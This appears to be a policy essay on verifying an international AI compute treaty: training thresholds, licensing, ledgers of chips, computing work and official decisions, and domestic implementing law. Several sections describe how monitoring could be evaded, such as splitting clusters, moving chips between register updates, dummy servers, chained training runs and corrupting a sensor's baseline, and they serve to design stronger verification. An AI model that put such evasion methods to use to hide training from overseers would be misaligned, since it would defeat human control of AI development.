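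The announcement requires only registration until the revised list takes effect. After that, a restricted technology will need a licence and a banned one will have to stay in China.

Rong Zhihui, writing in the magazine South Reviews, describes three tests for large models, and a model that meets any one of them becomes restricted:

- training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts;
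- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

According to Rong, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Most of this has little practical effect, because the rules exempt technology that is already public, and DeepSeek has released its model openly. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it would not be exempt.

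The ministry's reasons overlap with those of the treaty's supporters. In *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Export List*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) quote a spokesperson who wanted to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and to keep AI under human control. According to Rong, another motive for the new list is to let officials intervene earlier in cases like that of Manus, an AI agent developed in China. The company that developed it moved to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025. China blocked the sale the following April.

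The details suggest that the licensing rules are meant to keep valuable technology at home at least as much as to ensure safety. A Chinese company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit, and sell access to it worldwide over the internet without an export licence. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would require a licence. Releasing the same model openly, for anyone to download, would qualify for an automatic one. If the model were dangerous, open release should be controlled more strictly than installation for a particular customer.

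Still, the draft does better than the American framework on publication and participation. The ministries consulted research institutes and major companies before they published it, according to the official answers reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Plan Export Limits on 40 Technologies* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, adds that officials changed some technical criteria after companies raised concerns, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered without trouble, though a state-linked outlet is unlikely to report many problems. Exporters must also judge for themselves whether the rules cover their technology, so much depends on how clear the criteria are, including the ranking used for the top-ten test.

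The draft is modest evidence that a compute treaty could use terms the Chinese government already accepts, since its ministries have now proposed a legal threshold in FLOP. But the ministries proposed restricting the export of models and have not agreed to restrict their training.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A treaty agency could check the French regulator instead of handling the Lyon company's application itself. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. Each national regulator would apply agreed minimum standards to its own companies, and the organisation would check that the regulator was applying them.

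If a country had no certificate, others would ban imports of goods that rely on its AI and could refuse to sell it specialised chips. These penalties are costly to impose, so each state would normally prefer to leave them to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. Belfield's version, the Secure Chips Agreement, concentrates on hardware. Only countries whose AI regulation an international agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

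This has large advantages for the Lyon company. A French official would decide under French law, a French court could review the decision, and the training code could stay in France. Trager and colleagues expect domestic regulators to ease fears that inspectors will take a laboratory's secrets. They also propose that the organisation monitor companies for states that lack the staff to do it.

Pressure of this kind can work. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models for the proposal, publishes a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being listed reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

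But this pressure works only on states that need something others can withhold. Kenya needs imported chips. The United States designs most of the leading ones, and China makes some of its own, so the two countries whose training matters most have the least to fear from losing a certificate. A regulator that wants its country's leading company to win could also approve applications too easily, and the certifying body would have to detect this from outside the country. Trager and colleagues' scheme deliberately covers only civilian AI, leaving out systems that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, so it fails the test of equal treatment for state and private applicants.

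Decertifying a country also punishes people who have done nothing wrong. A careful university laboratory would lose its supply of chips because the government had neglected the national regulator. The certifying body could reduce this harm by letting such a laboratory apply to it directly and accept international monitoring.

### Permits for chemicals and wildlife

Two older treaties show how international permits work. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals originally imposed no general duty to license trade in them. By the mid-1990s rich countries had largely stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used mainly in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. Smugglers then brought CFCs in from countries that could still produce them, often labelling new material as recycled.

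In 1997 the parties agreed to license all imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, whether new, used or recycled. Each sale now leaves a record in both the exporting and the importing country. If India reports exporting 50 tonnes to a country that licensed only 30, the difference has to be explained. Many governments also check with each other before a shipment leaves, which can expose a forged import licence.

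The parties have since phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-damaging chemicals, and the ozone layer is recovering. Licensing was only part of the reason, because the chemicals also had few producers and industry found substitutes for most uses. AI chips have few producers too, but a developer who is refused a licence for a large training run has no substitute for that run.

Licensing also failed to detect a serious violation. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions fell after the discovery. Scientists could detect the violation by measuring the air because producers can't avoid releasing some of the chemical, whereas an illegal training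 run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), in force since 1975, splits permit decisions between two bodies. A scientific authority advises whether an export would harm the survival of the species, and a management authority checks that the seller obtained the animal or plant legally. For the most endangered species, the importing country must also issue a permit. A compute treaty could likewise have technical staff judge a model's danger and a separate office grant the licence.

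CITES has had some successes. Hunters had reduced the vicuña, a small relative of the llama, to perhaps 10,000 animals by the 1960s. There are now hundreds of thousands. Trade controls helped, along with hunting bans and rules that let Andean communities sell wool from live animals.

CITES permits have also been issued fraudulently. Around 2010 Guinea issued permits for more than a hundred chimpanzees to go to China as captive-bred animals, although Guinea had no facility that bred them. In 2013 a CITES committee recommended that other countries suspend commercial trade in listed species with Guinea. Two years later Guinean police arrested the former head of the office that had issued the permits. Requiring a second permit hadn't prevented the fraud, because Chinese officials accepted paperwork that they could have exposed as false by phoning a zoologist.

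These treaties support licensing chip transfers more than licensing training runs. A transfer has a buyer and a seller, who usually keep records that inspectors can compare, and each shipped chip has a serial number. A training run can happen entirely inside one country, and the only official with a record of it may have taken a bribe.

### Who can afford a licence

Licensing could be harder for small companies, which often lack lawyers to handle the paperwork. Belfield thinks this matters little if the threshold is high, because compliance would be a small part of the cost of a huge run and only a few companies would need approval, once or twice a year. At the same price of $2 an hour, with chips again running at half speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $112 million in chip rental.

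The argument fails at the treaty's lower threshold. A run of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $11,000, which a university department could pay. Under Article IV, the department would have to hand over its training code, arrange access to its data and possibly wait months, just as a company spending a hundred times more would. The agency could let applicants in this range use a short standard form and presume approval for familiar kinds of models. Article IV already allows such a presumption, but only if two-thirds of the council votes for it.

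ARI's blueprint protects small developers by covering only those that have both started a run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in a year. It would therefore not cover a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. China's draft is harder on small companies because it applies if a model meets any one of its tests. Its top-ten test could cover that company, but only if someone outside the company knew how good the model was.

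Fixed thresholds also become both too broad and too narrow over time. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps doubling every six months, it will be 64 times today's level in three years. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would then cover many models well behind the frontier. At the past rate of algorithmic progress, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would by then take less than 4 × 10^24, so models as capable as today's largest would fall below the limit.

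Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Belfield expects it to rise so that regulators can concentrate on the few most advanced models. The MIRI draft would have to lower its threshold, because it aims to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger. China's ministries promise to take outdated technology off their list, and ARI wants the regulator to review the figure on a fixed cycle and eventually define covered models by what they can do. Defining models by capability would make thresholds last longer, but developers would again depend on tests whose results they can't predict before training.

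If the council can lower the treaty's threshold, the treaty also needs a rule for training runs already under way. Suppose the agency has approved the Lyon company's twelve-day run and the council cuts the limit on day six. The company should be able to finish unless the agency shows that this particular model is dangerous. Otherwise an approval would give developers little assurance, and a developer with a doubtful project would have another reason not to seek one.

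## Ledgers of chips, computing work and decisions

A compute treaty would need three ledgers, recording who holds each chip, what the chips did, and what officials decided. If the council lowers the limit halfway through the Lyon company's training run, the company has to prove when the agency approved the run and on what terms. It could do so with the ledger of decisions, provided the agency can't secretly rewrite the entry.

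Different people write these entries, and they have different reasons to lie. A chip owner might keep listing a chip that it has secretly sold. A data-centre operator might describe a training run as ordinary customer traffic. An agency that missed a deadline might backdate its refusal.

Treaty proposals focus more on lies by owners and operators than on lies by officials. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of where chips are, five include reporting of how owners use them, and three would have inspectors re-run declared jobs. Their comparison covers only technical measures, so it has no category for official decisions. But a treaty with ledgers of chips and computing work, and none of decisions, would let officials check on companies but not the reverse.

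### Hashes, chains and signatures

The basic tool for protecting a record is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Good hash functions are designed so that nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash. If the agency publishes the hash of its chip register today and makes the register itself public in five years, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the register is unchanged.

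In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 500 records that the Lyon application arrived on 3 March. To change the date to 20 March, the agency would have to recompute the hash of entry 500 and of every later entry, and the newest hash would no longer match the copy the company had kept. If nobody outside the agency has a copy, the agency can rebuild the chain undetected.

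A hash also doesn't hide a short entry well. If the entry is just the number of chips at a site, a spy can hash every number from one to a million and see which result matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the entry before hashing it.

Hashes can also be arranged in a tree, with each pair of hashes combined into a new one until a single hash covers the whole register. An owner could then prove that its chip is among 100,000 registered chips by showing about 17 hashes, without seeing anyone else's entries.

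A digital signature can show which chip a measurement came from. Advanced AI chips contain a secret digital key. An inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it together with the measurement, and the inspector checks the signature with a matching public key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies theft of the secret key as the main danger, because another device could then impersonate the chip. A Chinese inspector would also have to trust Nvidia's list of which keys belong to which chips.

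None of these tools can ensure that an entry was true when it was recorded. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the men allegedly replaced servers that had already gone to China with dummies bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and how one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If an inspector had entered those serial numbers in a hash chain, the chain would have preserved the false record. Asking the servers to switch on and sign a random number would have exposed the dummies, because a sticker does not contain the cryptographic key needed to sign. The paper suggests using serial numbers as a first check and a signed reply as confirmation.

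### When a blockchain would help

A blockchain is a hash chain that several keepers share, with a rule for agreeing on the next entry. It is useful when the order of entries matters and the keepers don't trust any one keeper to decide it. Bitcoin needs this because somebody could otherwise spend the same coin twice.

The chip ledger mostly doesn't need a decentralised way to settle which transfers are valid, because under the MIRI draft the agency must approve every transfer of AI chips. It would already decide, for example, which buyer a reseller in Singapore may send a given chip to. The agency could sign the register each day and send its hash to every party. If it gave the US and Chinese governments different versions, they would find out by comparing hashes.

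The case for a blockchain is better for the ledger of decisions, since the agency itself may cheat. Several governments could each hold a copy and countersign new entries. But common protocols for this need at least 3*f* + 1 keepers to withstand *f* dishonest ones. A ledger kept only by the United States and China could not withstand cheating by either, because nobody else could settle which version was right. Four keepers could withstand one cheat, and ten could withstand three. A blockchain would therefore add little to a treaty between two governments, and a treaty with enough independent keepers to benefit from one would already have solved part of its accountability problem.

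Permanence also means that sensitive details cannot be removed. A clerk who enters the wrong owner can add a correction, but if an entry names a whistleblower, everyone who keeps the ledger has a permanent copy of the name. Such details should be stored outside the chain, which needs only their hash.

### Finding 400 missing chips

The chip ledger works like a stock account. Suppose a country that makes no AI chips starts the year with 90,000, imports 14,000, exports 3,000 and retires 1,000. It should have:

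90,000 + 14,000 − 3,000 − 1,000 = 100,000 chips

A full count would find only 99,600. The gap is 0.4 per cent, which sounds like a clerical error. But suppose each missing chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly an H100's rated speed on 16-bit numbers, and runs at 40 per cent of that. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the 400 chips could perform:

400 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

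That is over the MIRI draft's limit for a single training run. The calculation assumes that the owner has gathered the chips and linked them well enough to train one model. The result isn't very sensitive to the 40 per cent figure, since anything above 32 per cent would also exceed the limit.

Inspectors don't need a full count to discover the gap. They can pick 750 serial numbers at random from the 100,000 on the register and ask to see those chips. Each pick has a 99.6 per cent chance of being a chip that is really there, so the chance of finding at least one missing is about:

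1 − 0.996^750 ≈ 0.95

On average, the inspectors would find three missing chips in 750 checks. The number of checks needed depends on the share of registered chips that are missing. If only 100 of the 100,000 were missing, 750 checks would have a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 16 missing chips, the inspectors would have to check about 17,000.

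The calculation also assumes that the owner can't predict the sample, move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors or pass off a dummy as a real chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose a test that makes all three harder. The authorities would name chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald expect this to be a small burden because data centres already swap out faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one study of 1,056 chips. At that rate, a stock of 100,000 would have 450 swaps a year, so recalling 750 chips at once would be a substantial burden. Checking most of the sample on site and recalling a few dozen chips would be more practical.

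The swaps could also explain the gap innocently. If the country's data centres had returned 400 faulty chips to the manufacturer and nobody had recorded it, the account would look the same as it would after a theft. The MIRI draft avoids this confusion by counting a broken chip as working until the agency certifies its destruction, which justifies the extra paperwork.

Inspectors would find nothing wrong in the sample if the government had never registered the 400 chips. To catch the omission, they have to compare the register with records kept by others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests factory output logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large users. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would start with transfer reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

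The opening balance is harder to check. Epoch AI couldn't trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company, although it attributed 1.12 million of those to China. The US government couldn't easily fill in its own register either. According to Avellar and Grunewald, its export files show how many chips have been shipped over the years but not how many are at a site now. An account that started from such figures could be wrong by far more than 400 chips. A small gap wouldn't mean much until deliveries and inspections had matched for a year or two.

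### How often to update the register

Under the MIRI draft, each government would keep a register of the location, type and quantity of the chips in every covered cluster, how they are connected, and their serial numbers "where available". It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. At the speeds assumed above, 400 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 72 days, so someone could move them from a declared site after one update, train an illegal model and return them before the next. Both updates would be accurate, so the register alone would not reveal this. With monthly updates, the same scheme would take about 960 chips. The draft also includes other means of detection, including cameras and a ban on moving chips without notice.

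It also doesn't list clusters of 16 H100s or fewer. An owner could divide 400 chips into 25 lots of 16 and register none of them. The draft forbids splitting a cluster to avoid registration, but officials would have trouble spotting this without entries for small lots. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such chip but decided against it because they don't expect many to be left outside the register.

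Chips could report their location between updates. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply with a four-millisecond round trip must come from within 400 kilometres. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since the owner may have a poor connection. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very cheap for a treaty. They warn that a cheat could take over the servers or manipulate the route, and that a chip in a crate can't reply. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing such a system. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill that would require location checks on exported chips.

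### Accounting for the chips' time

A complete chip register does not show whether anyone used the chips for an illegal run. The ledger of computing work is meant to show this through compute accounting, in which an operator accounts for so much of its chips' time that too little is left for a violation.

With the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 1,000 chips has 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days, so its operator would have to account for at least 68 per cent of them to rule out a hidden run of that size. The share rises to 97 per cent for 10,000 chips and 99.7 per cent for 100,000. If the hidden run used the chips more efficiently than 40 per cent, the operator would have to account for even more. Compute accounting is therefore easiest at small sites and very demanding at the largest ones. A country can't reduce the required share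 by splitting its data centres on paper, because an illegal run could be spread across several of them.

There are two main ways to record the work. Scher and Thiergart call them a low-detail registry and a registry of training transcripts.

| | Low-detail registry | Training transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Type of job, model, project and size | Data, settings, random seeds and saved copies of the model |
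| What it can prove | Little by itself, though power and network readings can support it | That the chips did the declared training, if someone re-runs parts of it |
| Easiest way to cheat | Describe one large job as several small ones | Find a false transcript that leads to the same model |
| Main cost | Staff time and sensors | A computing centre that both sides trust |
| What a leak gives away | Which projects a company is working on, and when | Enough to copy the model |

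Storing the transcripts is cheap. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand saved copies would fill 70 two-terabyte drives. The drives would cost $6,300 at $90 each, the price used in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

Re-running is affordable too, because inspectors need to check only a sample. Suppose they divide a run of 10^24 FLOP into a thousand segments and the operator has falsified a hundred of them. Re-running 30 segments at random would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified segment. This would take about 21,000 chip-hours and cost $42,000 at $2 per chip-hour, compared with about $1.4 million for the whole run.

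A developer could still divide one large run into several legal ones, each starting from the model the last one produced. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart propose that every declared run start from random numbers that inspectors can regenerate from a recorded seed. If the starting numbers don't match the seed, the run was probably a continuation of an earlier one. Developers would need a separate rule for legitimate further training of an existing model.

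Re-running a segment is difficult mainly because it requires trust. The inspectors need the developer's code, data and model, which Scher and Thiergart think governments may come to guard as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. The work would have to happen in a data centre that revealed only whether the results matched. No American laboratory would send its best model to a data centre that it thought Chinese intelligence had bugged, and Chinese laboratories would have the same worry about one in Virginia.

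### What was ready by late 2026

Recording what chips did is much easier than checking the record. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that chip registries and training transcripts could both be ready in under a year, but that partial re-running would take one to five years and a mutually trusted data centre one to six. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, had already proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, so that inspectors could later compare it with the developer's records.

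*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from July 2025, describes plausible solutions to every technical problem it identifies, but predicts that states will be able to evade the chip-based methods and outside sensors until engineers do much more work on them. One mundane problem is that two chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so rerunning a job may not give exactly the same result, even if the job was reported honestly. For jobs that run a finished model, the paper suggests fixes such as recording the random seeds and using whole-number arithmetic.

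Outside sensors have since improved. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson clamped a sensor around a chip's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detector that had learned only from permitted work flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

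This is a very good result for one chip and a small model. But at the same rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need some way to combine the readings. That rate is also uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. Kimpson found a more serious weakness in the recording of permitted work from which the detector learns. If the operator corrupts that recording, the detector can miss hidden training and the inspectors may not notice. The recording therefore needs as much supervision as the chips.

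*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the trust problem using the data that flows in and out of a cluster. It does not cover undeclared chips. That is reasonable for a technical paper, but even a perfect ledger of computing work is of little use to a treaty unless the chip ledger is nearly complete.

A treaty signed now could start with chip registers and low-detail records of use, backed by on-site sensors and inspectors. Full transcripts would have to stay sealed at the data centre until there is a facility where both sides are willing to open them.

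### Who has to answer, and to whom

A ledger only supplies information, though it is often described as making its keepers accountable. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane define accountability as a relationship in which some people have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they haven't. Even a perfect record of misconduct therefore doesn't make anyone accountable if nobody has the right to judge or the power to punish.

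The ledger of computing work in the MIRI draft comes closest to this definition. The data-centre operator answers to the inspectors, the standard is that the chips did only permitted work, and the sanction is having to switch them off. The chip ledger fits fairly well for most countries. A French owner, for example, answers to the French government, which answers to the treaty agency and ultimately risks losing its supply of chips. This accountability fails for the United States and China, because each can block a finding against itself.

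The ledger of decisions fits least well. In the MIRI draft, the head of the agency answers to the United States and China, which can dismiss her, and the council's members also pay the agency's regular budget. If she approved American runs in a week and French ones in a year, a ledger would show the French government the unequal treatment, but it could do little about it.

Grant and Keohane distinguish a delegation view, on which those who entrusted the power are entitled to judge how it is used, from a participation view, on which those affected by it are. Under this treaty, the governments that signed it entrusted the power. The Lyon company did not, so on the delegation view it can only ask the French government to take up its complaint. On the participation view, the company itself has a claim to see the reasons for a refusal and to have someone review them. The participation view is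 better for a treaty that stops particular people from doing particular things, for the same reason that a state's consent is a poor substitute for theirs.

A ledger of decisions would also miss whatever officials don't write down. The informal request that delayed GPT-5.6, for example, would have left no entry. A treaty could provide that no refusal, pause or change of threshold has legal effect until it is in the ledger. The UN Charter has a similar rule against secret treaties, which bars states from relying on an unregistered treaty before any UN body. Officials could still make informal requests, but companies would know they were legally free to ignore them.

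### Who may read them

The people who could hold an official or company to account need to read the relevant ledger, but some of the same information would help a thief or an enemy. A list of every chip's location would help smugglers find chips to steal. It would also help an air force choose targets, which matters in a treaty that allows bombing as a last resort. Full training records would let a rival copy a model. A sensible division of access might look like this.

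| Ledger | Treaty agency | Other parties | Courts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Everything | Sites and quantities, in confidence | Entries in dispute | National totals and the hash of the register |
| Computing work | Results of checks, with code and data staying on site | Evidence of a suspected breach | Sealed evidence in a closed hearing | Number and size of approved runs, after a delay |
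| Decisions | Everything | Everything except technical secrets | The full file on the case | Outcome, reasons, dates and votes, with secrets removed |

Governments have accepted greater disclosure than these ledgers would require, and about deadlier technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, though they kept the coordinates from the public. Each side could have used the other's list to choose targets. The paper considers records of chip ownership much less sensitive than records of use, because a competitor can't do much with a data centre's address but could profit greatly from the model inside.

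The two closely related treaty drafts differ on how much of the ledger of computing work the agency must share. The MIRI draft forbids the agency to "filter or withhold" anything from the United States and China. *Article IV* of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft has the agency keep declared runs confidential unless it finds a breach, in which case it must give every party enough information to judge for itself.

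The *If Anyone Builds It* rule prevents the agency from condemning anyone on secret evidence, but nobody checks its decisions to clear a run. If its staff wrongly cleared an illegal American run, through incompetence or under pressure, they would never have to show anyone the file. Auditors from several countries could re-examine a random sample of cleared runs inside the agency's offices and publish only the number they disagreed with. The rule on breaches also needs a limit, because the evidence against an illegal run may include the method that made it dangerous, and sending that evidence to every party would spread the method.

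The MIRI draft requires the agency to give China all the information it has, which conflicts with the draft's rule that the agency keep whistleblowers' identities secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret data centre under her own name, she would have to rely on the agency to break its duty to share by withholding her identity. She could report anonymously, but anonymous reports are harder to follow up. The simplest fix is to exempt sources' identities from the duty to share.

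Even totals can reveal secrets. If a country has only one laboratory that could train a large model, publishing "one run approved" identifies the laboratory and tells its competitors what it is doing. To avoid this, the agency could delay publication by a year or combine small countries' figures into regional totals. It would have less justification for withholding how long it took to decide, how often it refused, and whether American applicants did better than others. Critics could use those figures to decide what to investigate, though the figures wouldn't prove bias, since some countries may submit worse applications.

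### What happened to the carbon ledgers

Governments have already tried treaty ledgers on a large scale. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change gave countries with emission targets a supply of units, each with a serial number and worth one tonne of carbon dioxide. Countries kept the units in national registries. From late 2007 the UN climate secretariat ran an International Transaction Log, which checked every proposed transfer between registries. A country couldn't sell a unit it had already used towards its target, or send the same unit to two buyers. Registries had to cancel any transfer that failed the check.

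That part of the system seems to have worked, but the log could check only the units, not whether emissions had fallen. Under one Kyoto scheme, Russia, Ukraine and other countries issued credits for projects that were supposed to reduce emissions. Anja Kollmuss, Lambert Schneider and Vladyslav Zhezherin estimated in 2015 that about three-quarters of those credits probably didn't represent any reduction beyond what would have happened anyway. The credits still had valid serial numbers and passed the log's checks. A chip ledger could fail in the same way if every recorded transfer was in order but the chips at the final site were dummies.

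An entry can also mean different things in two ledgers. In March 2010 Hungary sold nearly two million credits that companies had already used to meet their obligations under the European Union's emissions trading system. Kyoto's rules allowed the sale because Hungary hadn't used the credits towards its own national target, but EU rules barred companies from using them again. Some returned to Europe and appeared on BlueNext, a Paris carbon exchange, which suspended trading. If a national authority and the treaty agency defined a "retired" chip differently, somebody could sell a chip that one of them had already struck off.

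The thefts were simpler. In January 2010 criminals posed as the German emissions authority in emails, collected passwords on a fake website and moved about 250,000 permits out of companies' accounts. That November thieves took 1.6 million permits from the Romanian branch of the cement maker Holcim. After more thefts in January 2011, from registries including those of Austria and the Czech Republic, the European Commission halted transfers across the whole system. Because the thieves logged in as the owners, they didn't need to break the ledger, and the registries correctly recorded transfers that the owners hadn't wanted.

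The EU then moved the accounts into a single registry, with stronger login checks and a 26-hour delay before most transfers became final. A compute treaty should copy the delay for chip transfers, where a day hardly matters. Theft by changing an entry is less of a concern for chips than it was for carbon permits, because the chip would still be in its rack, whereas owning a permit meant only having it in an account. Approvals are the entries in a compute treaty most like carbon permits. Someone with an official's password could give a forbidden training run a genuine-looking licence, and the run might finish before anyone noticed. Approvals therefore need signatures from at least two officials and a waiting period in which either can object.

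Holcim's stolen permits had serial numbers, so the authorities could trace them. The company asked the European Commission to reveal where they were and freeze them, but the Commission refused, relying on rules that kept account information confidential, and the EU courts rejected Holcim's claim for damages. A government that reported 400 stolen chips to a treaty agency could be refused on the same grounds. It should be able to ask a judge or an independent panel to open the relevant ledger entries within days, because 400 chips can finish an illegal run in ten weeks.

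## Why a treaty needs domestic implementing law

A judge could open the ledger entries on 400 stolen chips only if her own country's law gave her that power. A compute treaty would bind the states that joined it, but companies and universities own most of the chips. Under the MIRI draft, France would promise to obey the training limits itself and to "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to break them, but a company in Lyon would not have promised anything.

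The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues expressly requires new statutes only in its article on forbidden research. For chips and training runs, it leaves each government to find its own legal means. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more explicit. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide for governments, explains that every party must adopt the measures it needs to meet its obligations, especially criminal laws, and report them to the convention's agency.

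Japan signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but no Japanese law specifically prohibited making the nerve agent sarin. In 1994 and 1995, the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in Matsumoto and on the Tokyo subway, killing more than 20 people. Prosecutors could charge the killers with murder, but the police had no clear power to act against sarin production beforehand. Parliament passed a ban within five weeks of the Tokyo attack. A compute treaty would also need domestic laws that let authorities act early, because it aims to stop a dangerous training run before it finishes.

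### From signature to national law

A government joining a treaty first signs it, approving the text and accepting a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. It then ratifies the treaty, formally agreeing to be bound. The obligations begin when the treaty enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997, 180 days after the 65th ratification. Miotti included ratification and a 60-day wait in his treaty. The MIRI draft has no article on ratification or a waiting period, although it sets a deadline for registering chips of 120 days after entry into force.

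Each country's constitution determines how a treaty takes effect in its domestic law. In a monist system, such as the Dutch one, a ratified treaty becomes part of national law without a separate act. In a dualist system, such as Britain's or India's, a treaty creates no rights or duties for private people until the legislature enacts them. Many countries combine the two systems.

A treaty provision is self-executing if a court can apply it without further legislation. The MIRI draft has one plausible example, a clause voiding any contract term that stops an employee from reporting violations. A Dutch judge could refuse to enforce such a term, but a British engineer would have to rely on existing whistleblower law until Parliament legislated.

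The training limit, however, would need an implementing act even in a monist country such as the Netherlands. If a Dutch company exceeded 10^24 FLOP, a judge could conclude from the treaty only that the Netherlands should have prevented it. The treaty does not define a crime, set a sentence or name an office to bring the case.

If a legislature does nothing, its country is still responsible. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Britain could therefore be in breach towards China while the British company that carried out the run had broken no law.

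### What the act has to contain

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, checks national laws against seven basic measures. Its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists them as definitions, controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, application to citizens abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a national authority. An act implementing a compute treaty would need most of these and several more.

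| Part of the act | What it settles | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | What counts as an AI chip, a cluster and a training run | A company argues that its machines fall outside the law |
| National authority | Which office administers the treaty | Each ministry leaves the work to another |
| Duties to report | Who declares chips and runs, and when | Police have to find every cluster themselves |
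| Licensing powers | Who may approve, refuse or stop a run | France has promised to stop runs, but no official can order it |
| Inspection powers | When national and foreign inspectors may enter | An owner can lawfully lock the door |
| Penalties | Fines, prison terms and seizure of chips | Breaking the limit costs the developer nothing |
| Trade secrets | Who may see code, and the punishment for leaking it | Developers withhold what inspectors need |
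| Appeals | Who reviews a decision, and how quickly | An official's mistake stands |
| Funding | Money for staff, testing and equipment | Applications pile up unread |
| Updating rule | How a new threshold becomes national law | The treaty and the statute set different limits |

The act should also cover citizens and companies abroad, as chemical weapons laws do. Otherwise a French developer could rent chips in a country outside the treaty and train a model there.

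Legislators couldn't copy the MIRI text unchanged into domestic law. It leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex, and Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad. The draft also presumes that anyone who breaches the training limits without authorisation aims to create superintelligence. That may be prudent between governments that distrust each other, but in a criminal trial it would let prosecutors skip proving intent. A university that miscounted its FLOP could then face the most serious charge in the act.

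The penalty needed to deter an illegal run depends on the chance of getting caught. If a developer expects to gain $50 million from the run and officials catch one in ten, the fine must exceed $500 million to make such runs unprofitable on average. A small company couldn't pay that, and a developer that expected to build the world's most powerful technology might not care. The act would therefore need prison terms and the power to seize chips as well as fines.

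The updating rule is where the chemical convention has had the most trouble. In 2019 its parties added new nerve agents to the most strictly controlled list, after a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury, England. The change took effect for every party in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW knew of only 82 of the 193 parties where the change applied in national law. Twelve more were working on it, and the other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW.

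A statute that refers to the treaty's own list can follow changes to it automatically, but if legislators copied the list into the statute, they have to amend it. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agency could lower the compute threshold overnight, for 30 days, but a statute that contained the figure 10^24 would not change in that time.

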